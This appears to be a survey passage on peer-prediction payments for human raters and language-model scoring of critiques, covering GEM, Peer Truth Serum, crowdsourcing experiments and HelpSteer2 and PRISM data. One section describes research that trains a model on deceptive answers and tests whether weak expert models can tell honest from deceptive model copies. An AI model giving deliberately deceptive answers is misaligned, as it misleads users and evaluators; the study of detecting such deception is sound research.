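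Adding the reviewed paper's abstract as a summary raised the average score gap between human and GPT-4 reviews from 2.9 to 5.4 and made it less variable. With the abstract, a human reviewer's total score would exceed GPT-4's 95% of the time after about 20 reviews, compared with about 135 without it. When the reviews weren't rewritten, the first mechanism's scores didn't separate GPT-4's reviews from human ones.

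These comparisons used models from 2023, and later models write better reviews. Xu and colleagues (2024) scored several newer models with a metric called GEM, which subtracts the baseline probability so that the average score estimates mutual information. Some large models outscored the human reviewers, even when the abstract served as the summary. Human reviewers came first only when the summary also included the strengths and weaknesses that the papers' authors had stated. Raters can paste in model-written text, so a requester would probably have to keep adding to the summary as models improve.

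### Attempts to raise the score

A payment rule for critiques must not let raters score higher through easy changes that don't improve the critique. Xu and colleagues compared GEM with asking GPT-4o to judge review quality directly. On the students' reviews, GPT-4o's scores correlated somewhat better with the instructor's grades (0.54, against 0.43 for GEM). But GPT-4o gave conference reviews higher scores after the researchers added meaningless sentences or had a language model rephrase the reviews, and GEM didn't. GPT-4o also preferred reviews written from the abstract alone.

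In a 2026 paper, Xu and colleagues repeated such tests on seven datasets of peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. They also introduced a score that applies Robertson and Koyejo's question to individual statements. A language model splits the peer's text and a text about an unrelated item into statements, then checks which of them the rater's text supports. The score rises when the rater's text supports the peer's statements and falls when it supports the unrelated ones.

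| Method | Failed to penalise lost information (37 tests) | Rewarded a manipulation (30 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| GEM | 5 | 7 |
| Same-source question, whole text | 15 | 0 |
| Same-source question, single statements | 3 | 0 |
| Direct judging, four language models | 4 to 10 | 18 to 26 |

The manipulations included padding, rephrasing and making every claim more extreme. One of GEM's failures was on rephrased reviews from ICLR 2026, though the gain from rephrasing was only 0.07 standard deviations. Xu and colleagues' instructions let the language model reorganise the review, and they suspect this made the review easier to match with the others.

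The score for single statements looks like the best candidate for paying human raters, but the evidence is indirect. Only two of the seven datasets compared a text with a peer's text, and the others used a reference answer. The manipulations were also fixed in advance, whereas paid raters would keep trying new ones. The score's correlation with human ratings of quality was between 0.20 and 0.47 on the four datasets that had such ratings, lower than for most of the direct judges. Even if the score is hard to game, paying raters by it may reward good critics too little for their extra work.

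A requester with a trusted critique to compare against doesn't need peers. *ElicitationGPT* (Wu and Hartline, 2024) uses a language model to summarise texts and answer questions about them, then applies an ordinary proper scoring rule. This would suit a small set of test items with expert critiques.

### Scoring and training language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen) uses the gain in predictability to evaluate and train language models. Its experiments are the largest test of whether this score favours honest free-form answers. The participants are models, so the experiments don't show how human raters would respond if they were paid according to the score.

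The algorithm works as follows:

1. Several models answer the same question in their own words, including their reasoning.
2. The algorithm takes one answer as the source and another as the target.
3. A separate language model, called the expert, calculates the log-probability of the target answer with and without the source answer in front of it. The source earns the difference.
4. The algorithm repeats this for every pair of answers and every expert, and adds up each participant's scores.

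The experts only supply probabilities and never say which answer is better. They can be much weaker than the models they score. The theory also includes a score for how accurate their forecasts are, but the experiments didn't use it.

Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions from 85 subject areas, removed the answer keys and had models answer at length. In the training experiment, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, then on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer prediction score. An expert model with only 135 million parameters calculated the scores. The second round of training restored most of the accuracy lost to the deceptive training, and worked better than training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge model.

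Qiu and colleagues also compared honest and deceptive copies of the same model. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the honest copy of a 3-billion-parameter model scored higher on 80% of questions. Direct judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the model was more than 100 times the expert's size. They explain that a weak expert can't solve the question alone, so its forecast depends heavily on the source answer, and a misleading answer makes the forecast much worse. A stronger expert isn't always better. When a 3-billion-parameter expert scored copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, the honest copy scored higher on only 44% of questions.

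The scores tracked correctness best in subjects with definite answers. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. These results are discouraging for critiques of tone or style, although accuracy on exam questions is a poor measure of the quality of a literary judgment.

To test whether peer prediction simply rewards similarity to the majority, Qiu and colleagues used participants from different model families, with equal numbers of honest and deceptive ones. The advantage of weak experts remained. But the majority clearly mattered in another test, which had four participants. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once half the participants were deceptive. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers scored higher, and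 the results were mixed only when three of the four participants were deceptive.

The paper also proves that honesty remains nearly optimal when participants and experts have different priors, if there are enough of both. The number that guarantees this grows with the logarithm of the number of possible answers, and free text has an enormous number of them. Suppose the two quantities that measure how much beliefs vary add up to 10, the tolerated gain from lying is 1 point, and the result should hold with 95% probability. About 720 participants and as many experts are then enough for a question with four possible answers, and about 800,000 of each are enough for free text of up to 1,023 characters. Far fewer may also be enough, but a requester with three raters per answer can take little assurance from the theorem.

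Computing time is less of an obstacle. With two participants and one expert, a run over all the questions took 20 to 80 hours on one GPU, or about 2 to 8 seconds per question.

### Errors in the probabilities

Every guarantee for these payments depends on the language model's forecasts, and small errors add up over a text. An average error of 0.02 per token in a 200-token critique adds up to 4 points, more than the 2.9-point gap between human and GPT-4 reviews. The 2026 paper by Xu and colleagues proves that a rater can gain at most twice the largest estimation error from manipulation, but this bound is useful only if that error stays small even for odd texts written to exploit it.

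Much of the language model's error may be harmless. If the model underestimates the probability of the peer's wording by the same amount whatever the rater wrote, the rater's best report doesn't change. Only errors that favour some critiques over others distort the incentive. A requester can check for these errors before paying anyone, by damaging old critiques in known ways and seeing whether their scores fall. The choice of model also seems to matter fairly little, since Xu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 between the scores that reviewing models received from a small and a large version of Llama 3.1.

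### Predictable phrasing

Stock phrases are a harder problem, because anything that makes the peer's text easier to predict raises the score. When Lu and colleagues replaced a conference review with a review of another paper, the score fell by 55 points if the reviews kept their original wording and by 21 if they had been rewritten. They suspect that much of the difference came from summaries of the paper, which most reviewers include. Rewriting removes such material but can also remove useful detail, such as the exact dose in a medical critique.

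Rewriting also doesn't stop a group of raters from gaining by all submitting the same unusual sentence. As with numeric ratings, comparing each critique with a critique of an unrelated item removes that gain.

### Insights that no peer shares

In the dosing error example, 40% of peers also reported the error. Suppose it is much harder to see and only 2% of peers report it, while the language model still forecasts 40%. A rater who reports it then averages −0.41 and one who leaves it out averages about 0.01, so the most observant rater loses money by being honest. A more accurate language model would remove this loss but wouldn't turn it into a reward, because an insight can't improve a forecast of other critiques if it carries no information about them.

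Qiu and colleagues offer a partial reply. A well-informed answer can help predict a less informed one, because someone who solves a tricky problem often knows where others will go wrong. A rater who finds the hidden error might also know that peers will praise the answer's clear layout. The rater would need to report only the error if the language model could perfectly predict that praise from it, but real models are imperfect, so the rater has reason to add the praise to their own critique, whether or not they agree with it.

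The requester can instead pay directly for some insights that only one rater reports. If a rater writes that a dose is twice the safe maximum, a pharmacist can check the claim in a minute, and the requester could pay a bonus if it is true. This does not work for a complaint that a story's ending feels unearned, because there is no fact to look up.

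## How people behave when paid this way

Honesty can be the best response when peers are honest, but people may not expect their peers to be honest, and they may not understand how the payment works. Gao, Mao and colleagues reported the first controlled online experiment on whether peer prediction leads people to report honestly in *Trick or Treat* (2014), and found that most participants did not report honestly.

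### A game about candy

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk played in groups of three or four. Each group imagined visiting a house on Halloween. The house was equally likely to be one of two types. One type gave out M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70% of the time, and both gave out gummy bears otherwise. Each player privately received one candy and then claimed to have received either M&M's or gummy bears. A payment table visible to the players set their rewards by comparing their claims.

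Gao and colleagues tried four payment tables, and honesty was an equilibrium under all of them. Players first had to pass a quiz on the rules, then stayed in the same group for 20 or 30 rounds. They saw a summary of each other's earlier claims but couldn't talk. They earned a dollar for taking part, plus their average reward per round.

| Payment table | Average reward if all are honest | Reward if all make the same claim | Games that ended with everyone making the same claim | Games that ended in honest play |
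|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching on M&M's pays most | $0.91 | $1.50 (M&M's) or $1.20 (gummy bears) | about 46% on M&M's | at most 5% |
| Both matches pay the same | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% on gummy bears | under 4% |
| Breaking a unanimous claim pays more | $0.90 | $0.80 | not an equilibrium | none |
| Unanimous claims pay very little | $0.50 | $0.15 | under 2% | none |

Under the first table, a third of the players claimed M&M's throughout and another third switched to claiming them. Under the second table, players had no reason to prefer either candy, but gummy bears were slightly more common, and some players said they had used this to coordinate. The last two tables stopped players from settling on one candy but didn't make them honest. Under the third, more than half the players made claims that had little to do with their candy, perhaps because they couldn't work out a good strategy.

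Another group played alone for a flat 90 cents per round. Two-thirds of them told the truth throughout, so peer prediction made honesty less common in this game.

The game favoured flat pay because looking at a candy takes no effort and players on a flat fee had nothing to gain by lying. Gao and colleagues accept that peer prediction may do better when honest reporting takes more work. They also suggest giving players new partners each round to make coordination harder. A requester could also hide the other raters' reports. Workers on such platforms still talk to each other on forums, though, and Gao and colleagues monitored these to keep people from discussing the game.

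### Bonuses for matching a number

Faltings, Pu and colleagues (2014), in *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation*, object that a repeated game requiring little effort is very different from normal online work. They instead gave workers a tedious task with a numeric answer, which was to count the cameras, phones and similar devices in a photograph of a crowd. The correct count was 34. Some workers first read that earlier images had contained 60 devices on average, some read that the average was 34, and others got no hint.

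Two of the payments used a simple form of neighbourhood matching, giving a bonus if a worker's count was within 1 of another worker's. One paid a fixed four cents. The other, a simplified Peer Truth Serum, paid one cent for a match near the hinted average and six cents for any other match. The table shows how far the workers' average count was from 34.

| Payment | No hint | Hint of 60 | Hint of 34 |
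|---|---|---|---|
| Flat five cents | 1.1 | 5.6 | 2.9 |
| Bonus for a "reasonable count" | 2.3 | 6.7 | 9.1 |
| Fixed bonus for a match | 0.3 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| Peer Truth Serum | not tested | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Bayesian Truth Serum | 7.2 | 11.7 | 8.2 |

With the false hint, the Peer Truth Serum did significantly better than the flat fee (p = 0.009), but its advantage over the fixed bonus was not quite significant (p = 0.06). The Bayesian Truth Serum had the largest error both with no hint and with the false hint. It also confused workers, 28.5% of whom found the task difficult, compared with 9% under the other payments.

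The Peer Truth Serum result has several possible explanations. Offering more for counts away from 60 may have pushed workers away from that number whether or not they counted carefully. The correct hint provides a partial check on this explanation. With that hint, the payment gave less for matching on the true answer, yet the average count stayed within about two of it. The level of pay may also have mattered, since the error with the false hint fell from 5.6 to 2.8 when Faltings and colleagues cut the flat fee to one cent.

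These are also errors in the average count, so counts that are too high can cancel counts that are too low. Averaging would help much less with only a few ratings per answer, as in most data for reward models.

Faltings and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Huang and Fu that also had numerical answers. Workers counted the nouns in a list of 30 English words. A bonus for agreeing with a randomly chosen peer made them more accurate, and it worked better than a bonus for matching known answers.

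Later trials of the Peer Truth Serum found smaller benefits. Radanovic and colleagues used a version for peer grading in a real class, and Timko and colleagues (2023) used one to collect online workers' reports about themselves. Lehmann describes the improvements in data quality as slight but significant. In both trials, the researchers explained only the payment's basic features, and it is unclear whether participants understood how it worked.

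### Telling people that honesty pays

*Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared social and financial incentives for workers who analysed a website's content. Workers were more accurate when the researchers asked them to think about their peers' responses and tied money to doing so. Most other incentives had weak effects. One of the successful treatments used a description of the Bayesian Truth Serum, so the improvement could have come from the description, the money or the act of thinking about peers.

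Most trials of the Bayesian Truth Serum have the same problem. Researchers rarely explain the formula to participants. They follow Prelec's advice and tell them that they will earn the most by being truthful. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method and points out that it would work equally well if the researchers never calculated the scores. These trials therefore test the effect of that message more than the effect of the payment.

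The message often works. Weaver and Prelec (2013) asked people which names they recognised from lists that included made-up names, and in some experiments paid them for every name they claimed to know. The message almost eliminated the resulting exaggeration. In another experiment, people asked how much of their earnings they would hypothetically donate said 77% without the message and 47% with it. When the donations were real, people gave 44%.

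Barrage and Lee (2010) found a weaker effect when students voted on donating to a public good. Among students who voted hypothetically, 81% were in favour without the message and 66% with it, compared with 40% of those whose votes counted. Warning students that people tend to give socially desirable answers worked as well as the message. In a survey about health, well-being and language skills, the message did not change the answers.

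Weaver and Prelec also ran an experiment without the message, in which participants saw only their scores after each answer. These participants claimed to know fewer made-up names as the survey went on, so people may be able to learn from the payment itself. But in an online experiment with coin flips and dice, showing people their scores added little to the effect of the message.

In a long rating job, it is risky to rely on telling raters that honesty earns the most. The message is true only if their peers are honest and the theory's other assumptions hold. If it is false, raters who see their payments could find out, and would then have reason to distrust the requester's other instructions.

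Lehmann describes a recent test in which participants received a full explanation of the rewards and no hint that honesty was best. They had to work out which of two boxes of coloured marbles was the "true" one, and could draw a marble from it by doing an extra unpaid task. Those whose pay depended on other participants' choices did more of these tasks than those on a flat fee, but fewer than those who bet on the correct answer. The extra work made their choices more accurate. This is direct evidence that peer payments can encourage effort, although the choice had only two options.

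Karger and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment on numeric forecasts with 1,284 participants. They told some participants that they would earn the most by predicting the answers of a separate group of highly skilled forecasters. These participants were more accurate than those paid a flat fee, and about as accurate as those paid according to the real outcomes. But people may trust a panel of experts to be close to the truth much more than they trust another rater.

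None of these experiments paid people for written critiques, and none used random bins or quantiles. The numeric trials suggest that people respond sensibly to a simple instruction, such as matching a peer to within 1 or predicting an expert. No one knows yet whether they would respond to a payment of 4.75 for one pair of scores and 4.5 for another.

### When raters ask the same language model

Raters can now also ask a language model for the answer. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which up to 40% of Mechanical Turk workers used one to cheat at summarising text. If two raters copy the same model without reading the item, their reports agree, and any scheme that pays for agreement rewards them.

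Payments for closeness reward raters who copy a model's score, even if they disguise the copying. Suppose a model gives a score of 7.6, and two raters each shift it by a random amount of up to 0.3 before reporting it. Their scores will rarely be identical, so an exact-match payment on a scale in tenths would usually give them nothing. But their scores differ by only 0.2 on average. With a uniform prior and neighbourhood bins two points wide, each rater earns about 4.5, compared with the 1.40 that the honest rater in the earlier example expected.

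Subtracting chance agreement doesn't solve the problem here, just as it doesn't with graders who judge essays by length. Suppose a model labels 30% of chatbot answers unsafe, and honest raters each flag 70% of those answers and 20% of the others. Any two honest raters both flag 58% of the answers labeled unsafe and 12% of the others. The table shows the average payment per item under correlated agreement and under Zhang and colleagues' method.

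| Pair of raters | Correlated agreement | Zhang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Both copy the model | 0.42 | 0 |
| One copies and one is honest | 0.21 | 0 |

Under correlated agreement, a rater who copies alone earns less than an honest rater. But once more than about 23% of peers copy, copying pays more, even before counting the time it saves.

### Conditioning on the model's label

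In Zhang and colleagues' method, the requester also has a language model label the items, and scores raters only on agreement that the model's label doesn't explain. To do this, the requester groups the items by the model's label and applies correlated agreement within each group. The requester then uses only items from the same group to determine which pairs of human labels count as a match and how much agreement to expect by chance.

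In the safety example, raters who copy the model always write "unsafe" within one group and "safe" within the other. Two such raters agree as often on different items as on the same item, so their average score is zero. Honest raters still earn something because they notice differences between answers that the model gives the same label.

In the theory, each worker has two signals for an item: a careful judgment, which takes effort, and a low-effort signal, such as a language model's answer. A worker's two signals are related only through the true answer, but different workers' low-effort signals can also share errors, because language models learn from similar data. Workers may combine their signals in any way. A worker using a naive strategy judges some items carefully and, on the rest, copies the model or answers at random.

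Zhang and colleagues prove a guarantee for each of two assumptions:

- For any strategy, honesty is best up to a small error if the requester's label accounts for nearly everything that a worker's cheap signal reveals about the true answer and about other workers' cheap signals. The bound on this error can grow with the cube of the number of categories.
- For naive strategies, careful work is best if two careful judgments are more strongly related within the groups than two copied answers are, or than a copied answer and a careful one.

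The first assumption is hard to relax. If copied answers still share something the requester's label misses, raters can sometimes gain by blending their judgment with the model's, for example by writing "no" only when both judgments are "no". But they still have to read the item to do this, so it is an unlikely way to avoid work.

### Tests with simulated cheaters

Zhang and colleagues used two existing datasets. In the first, five Mechanical Turk workers labelled each of 3,459 social media comments as hateful, offensive or toxic. The second contains 10,461 comparisons between two language models' answers to the same prompt, the kind of data used to train reward models. Two ordinary raters and two experts rated their preference in each comparison from 0 to 4.

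They first checked the two assumptions with labels from five language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The assumption for arbitrary strategies generally failed, because two runs of the same model remained related after conditioning on a third. The assumption for naive strategies generally held, as long as the requester used the same model as the cheaters.

They then replaced some workers with simulated cheaters who copied GPT-4, answered at random, or usually gave the most common label. The table shows the probability that a randomly chosen original worker scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater. Chance would give 0.50.

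| Labels | Output agreement | Correlated agreement | Statistical model of worker errors | Conditioned on GPT-4's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Offensive | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Toxic | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Preference between answers | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 |

The new method improved slightly on correlated agreement for social media comments but greatly for preferences. It was also more reliable on the preference data. For the least favourable tenth of mixtures of cheaters, its figure was 0.77 or lower, while the figures for the other three methods were 0.43 or lower, so those methods tended to rank cheaters above real workers.

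In nearly all the tests, the requester could beat correlated agreement by labelling only half of the items. A requester who doesn't know which model the cheaters use can calculate a score for each likely model and keep the lowest.

This is good evidence that the method can detect simple copying, but it doesn't show how people would respond to being paid this way. The test also treats all the original workers as honest, though some may have cheated. When copiers are rare or use many different models, Zhang and colleagues find that older methods work well too. The models they used date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may predict human judgments better. If so, honest raters would have less to add and would earn less.

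### What a version for scores would have to estimate

Zhang and colleagues built the method for categories. With five grades, the requester has to estimate the probability of each of the 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 combinations of two human grades and a model's grade. A scale in tenths with 101 values would have about a million combinations. A version for scores would instead need a statistical model of how human scores spread around the model's score, and of how closely two raters agree after accounting for that score.

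Neighbourhood matching could use the first of these estimates in place of the public prior R. Suppose a model gives the answer 8, and half of human ratings of such answers fall in the bin around 8. A match in that bin would then pay 2 instead of 5, and a lone rater who copied the 8 would expect to earn 1, the same as for any other uninformed report. But if the estimate came from older, honest ratings, two raters who both copied the 8 would still earn 2 each. To avoid this, the requester would have to use ratings from the current job, in which widespread copying would raise the share near 8 and reduce the payment.

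The requester would also have to know how much the model's scores vary from run to run. Suppose all scores are normally distributed, with correlations of 0.5 between two honest raters, 0.6 between each rater and the model, and 0.9 between two runs of the model. The table shows the correlation that remains between the raters' scores after the requester conditions on the average score from its own runs of the model.

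| Runs the requester averages | Two honest raters | Two raters who copy separate runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.09 |

With a single run, paying for the remaining correlation would still reward copiers more than honest raters. Categorical labels hide much of the variation between runs, because two runs often produce the same label. Averaging more runs lets honest raters earn more than copiers, but they lose most of their reward. With ten runs, the mutual information between honest raters' scores falls from 0.144 to about 0.015, so the requester would need to pay almost ten times as much per unit of mutual information to give them the same incentive.

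Zhang and colleagues sketch an extension to written critiques in which GPT-4 turns each review into a list of 19 numbers. Another option is the synopsis mechanism, in which the requester can add a model's critique to the summary.

### Suggestions that raters accept in good faith

Raters can also come to share a language model's judgments without trying to cheat. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 annotators label excerpts from community conversations, for pay that did not depend on agreement. Some worked alone, and others saw a language model's suggested labels. In the main experiment, five annotators labelled each of 200 excerpts from New York conversations, choosing from 20 themes related to health and vaccination.

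The overlap between annotators' majority labels and GPT-4's suggestions was 40% when the annotators worked alone. It rose to between 81% and 87% when they saw the suggestions, depending on how the interface presented them. The share of labels on which all five annotators agreed with GPT-4 rose from 8% to as much as 38%.

GPT-4's suggestions also changed what the data seemed to show. Annotators found four excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data when they worked alone, and 19 when they were given the suggestions as plain text.

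The annotators seem to have kept paying attention. They took at least as long as those who worked alone, although they also had to rate the suggestions, and they failed about as many comprehension questions. They may have found many of the suggestions reasonable, since these excerpts often had more than one plausible label.

Paying for agreement would reward these annotators for following the suggestions. Conditioning on GPT-4's labels would remove that reward, but it would also stop rewarding annotators who read an excerpt carefully and accept the suggestion, because they submit the same label as those who copy it. Zhang and colleagues leave separating harmful copying from useful assistance to future work. A requester who wants independent judgments can at least collect each rating before showing the rater any suggestion.

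## A reward-model rating job from start to finish

One public dataset already has most of what a neighbourhood payment requires. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes how the chipmaker NVIDIA gathered scores for two AI responses to each of 10,681 prompts, or 21,362 responses in total. The data supplier Scale AI provided about 1,000 raters in the United States, who scored every response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Their screening largely followed that of an earlier dataset, *HelpSteer* (2023), whose raters took a training course ending with a test on 35 sample responses.

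At least three people rated each response, and two more joined if the first three were more than 2 points apart on helpfulness. Wang and colleagues then kept the three ratings that agreed most. At least two people reviewed each rating, and the supplier threw out the work of raters who regularly disagreed with others. Finally, the researchers removed about a tenth of the responses because their ratings were still too far apart. The finished dataset left out about half of all the ratings.

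The table shows agreement between raters as a weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If every rater gives each grade as often as the other raters do, kappa equals the correlation between two raters' scores.

| Attribute | At first | After clearer guidelines and checks | In the finished dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
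| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

The later figures rise partly because the researchers and the supplier discarded ratings that disagreed with others. A peer-payment scheme would compare reports before any were discarded, so raters should expect less agreement than the last two columns suggest. The correlation of 0.5 in the earlier examples is therefore realistic for helpfulness but too high for coherence. Coherence scores averaged 3.64 out of 4, which left little variation for raters to agree on. If scores are normally distributed, the first column implies mutual information of about 0.12 for helpfulness and 0.015 for coherence. A requester who paid for information would have to pay about eight times as much per unit of information for coherence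 as for helpfulness to give raters the same incentive to judge carefully.

Discarding the work of raters who disagree with others is a kind of peer payment if the raters know about it and lose money by it. They then have a reason to shift their scores toward what most people would give.

### A payment for five grades

A neighbourhood payment also needs R, the public prior. Wang and colleagues report a mean helpfulness of 2.87 and a standard deviation of 1.27, and the shares in the table below are one distribution that fits both figures. Bins two grades wide can group the grades only as 0, 1–2 and 3–4 or as 0–1, 2–3 and 4. The table averages the Peer Truth Serum's payments over both groupings, with C set to 1.

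| Grade | Share of ratings | Payment if the peer gives the same grade | Payment if the peer gives the next grade up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 9.19 | 2.94 |
| 1 | 9% | 5.21 | 2.27 |
| 2 | 13% | 3.49 | 1.22 |
| 3 | 28% | 1.93 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 42% | 1.90 | – |

Raters should be honest under this payment if they think that opinions simply vary, but they have reason to exaggerate if they believe that each response has a true quality, as they do on a finer scale. The next table assumes a correlation of 0.5 between raters' underlying impressions and, for each grade, a rater whose impression is in the middle of that grade's range.

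| Honest grade | Expected payment for honesty | Best report | Expected payment for the best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.06 | 0 | 3.06 |
| 1 | 1.78 | 0 | 2.03 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 0 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 1.07 | 2 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 1.32 | 4 | 1.32 |

A correlation of 0.7 doesn't fix this. The best reports for honest grades of 1, 2 and 3 are then 0, 1 and 2.

With only five grades, correlated agreement is also a strong alternative to neighbourhood matching. It learns from the data which pairs of grades count as a match, and would have to estimate just 25 combinations. Three ratings for each of 21,362 responses give about 64,000 pairs of ratings to estimate them from. However, Wang and colleagues note that the same raters seldom shared many responses, so a requester could not learn a separate rule for each pair of raters.

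The requester would also need to update the prior regularly. The average coherence score was 3.30 in HelpSteer and 3.64 in HelpSteer2, because stronger models wrote the newer responses. In distributions that fit the two datasets, the share of 4s, the top grade, rises from about 46% to 72%. If the requester had set R from the older data, a rater who always wrote 4 for coherence would have earned about 1.57 per response under the exact-match Peer Truth Serum, instead of the 1 that an uninformed report should earn.

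### Answers that only one person rated

In many datasets, raters have no peer to be compared with. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people from 75 countries chose their own topics, talked to 21 language models and rated the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100, which the raters couldn't see. The dataset contains 68,371 rated replies.

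Kirk and colleagues searched for cases in which different people had rated identical replies to identical prompts, and found 40. Only two people had rated the reply in 26 of these, and many involved greetings. On average, the highest and lowest scores for the same reply were 35 points apart. One reply to "Hello" received scores of 1, 24 and 100, and a reply that answered "yes" to "Does God exist?" received 71, 17 and 17.

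Peer payment is therefore impossible for nearly all of the dataset. A requester could show each conversation to a second person, but that person would be judging a reply to somebody else's question. If the requester wants to know whether people like the answers to their own questions, the second rating would not measure that.

### Strict and lenient raters

Neither dataset records what raters expected from their peers, so neither can test the shared-prior assumption directly. They do show that people use the same scale differently, which makes it harder to believe that they all expect the same scores. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, models this with a separate offset and slope for each rater:

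rater's score = slope × reward model's score + offset + error.

A lenient rater has a high offset, and a rater who uses only the middle of the scale has a low slope. Both are hard to estimate from a few ratings, so Raj pulls each rater's estimates toward the average for all raters. The weight on the rater's own estimate is τ²/(τ² + V), where τ² is the variance between raters and V is the uncertainty in that estimate.

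Raj tested this on 1,394 PRISM participants by predicting scores not used to fit the model. With one slope and offset shared by all raters, the typical error was 25.5 points out of 100. Giving each rater their own slope and offset reduced it to 23.3, and nearly all the gain came from the offsets. Differences in how people use the scale therefore account for only about 16% of the squared error. The individual adjustment reduced accuracy at about three ratings per person and began to help at about five. It made predictions worse for 28% of raters.

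Leniency affects peer payments even if everyone knows how common each score is. In the earlier example with a uniform prior and bins two points wide, raters who know they score one point above their peers can expect to be paid 1.40 if they correct for it and 1.15 if they don't. Raters who don't know they are lenient earn less than other, equally careful raters. The requester can't fix this by also asking for forecasts, because on a continuous scale no payment that uses them makes honesty strictly best for every possible prior.

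Instead, the requester could calibrate the scores before matching them, by subtracting each rater's average and dividing by the spread of their scores. Raters who agree about the responses but use the scale differently would then match more often. Calibration also removes the reward for uniform shading or exaggeration, because stretching every score by the same factor doesn't change a rater's calibrated scores.

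The method needs enough responses per rater, and the requester has to assign them at random. HelpSteer2's raters scored roughly 130 responses each, counting the ratings that the researchers later discarded. Helpfulness scores had a standard deviation of 1.27, so chance differences between batches would shift a rater's average by only about 0.11. With ten responses each, the shift would be 0.4, and calibration would penalize raters for being assigned good or bad batches.

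Raters could also game the calibration if they could tell which responses have a second rater. Suppose only half do, and a rater gives an average score to every response without one. This reduces the spread of their scores by 29%, so the requester stretches the paid scores by 41%, and the rater can exaggerate again. Paying on every response, or hiding which ones determine pay, prevents this. Raj's version has a different weakness as a basis for payment, because it measures each rater against a reward model, and raters who imitate that model's scoring patterns would look the best calibrated.

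Kirk and colleagues point out that someone who scores everything low may be a harsh marker, or may belong to a community that the models serve badly. In the second case, calibration would erase a real complaint. PRISM can't separate these explanations, because people rated replies to different prompts. With several raters per response, a requester could at least see whether a rater scores low on everything or only on certain topics.

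### Ratings without a settled opinion

Peer prediction assumes that raters form an impression they could report. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often give a score without having a real opinion. One PRISM participant scored the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone gave identical content different scores, and judged that the person had no opinion in 25 of them and had formed one on the spot in 14.

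These cases don't show how common the problem is, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected only those with a gap of at least 15 points. Kirk and colleagues found that when two models gave the same participant an identical reply, the median gap between the two scores was 1 point. Better evidence comes from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts are. For three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words, a rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, but more than 30 points apart 17% of the time.

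In Ghafouri and colleagues' analysis, the more consistent half of the raters gave prompts harm ratings 13.2 points higher (out of 100) than the less consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half would therefore raise the overall average by about 6.6 points, although they report in the abstract that filtering out inconsistent raters moved it by over 13. In simulated panels of five, using only the more consistent half changed the majority verdict on 17 prompts.

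Their measure of consistency is also questionable. It compares how much a rater's scores vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across randomly chosen prompts. A rater who marks the whole theme as harmful would therefore look more consistent than one who carefully separates mild prompts from serious ones. This could explain part of the 13-point gap.

When raters have no opinion about an item, every report has the same expected payment under the Peer Truth Serum if R is accurate, so the payments give them no reason to think harder. The payments could still help a requester find these items, because honest raters would earn no more than chance on them. But if raters all react to the same superficial wording, they will agree and be rewarded for it.

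### What distorted scores do to the reward model

If all raters shade or stretch their scores equally, the ranking of the responses stays the same, but the size of the scores still matters when the reward model is used to train another model. This training raises the reward while limiting how far the model drifts from its starting point (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). If all gaps between rewards are half as large, a given drift penalty counts twice as much relative to the reward. A developer can correct for this by halving the penalty, but only if they know about the shading. In one reinforcement-learning test by Raj, training on the uncorrected reward collapsed once the model had drifted far enough, while training on the calibrated reward did not.

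If raters shade all their scores on an attribute toward the average by the same proportion, rankings can also change once the developer adds attributes together. With normally distributed impressions and HelpSteer2's initial levels of agreement, paying for closeness would lead raters to report helpfulness scores only 47% as far from the average as their honest scores, and coherence scores only 17% as far. Coherence would then have about a third of the weight the developer intended relative to helpfulness.

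Uneven distortion does more damage. Under the five-grade payment above, raters could report 0 for every response they would honestly grade 0, 1 or 2, and the reward model would no longer learn to tell a poor response from a terrible one. If only some raters respond to the payment, the order of two responses can reverse. A strategic rater might report 0 for a response they would honestly grade 2, while an honest rater gives a worse response a 1. Having the same person rate both responses to a prompt, as in HelpSteer2, removes differences in leniency from the comparison but doesn't stop that person from merging grades.

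Too many top scores are a particular problem because developers often want to find the best of several good answers. With 42% of ratings at 4, two unrelated responses would both get the top grade about 18% of the time, even from honest raters. Any payment that leads raters to give more 4s instead of 3s would increase these ties.

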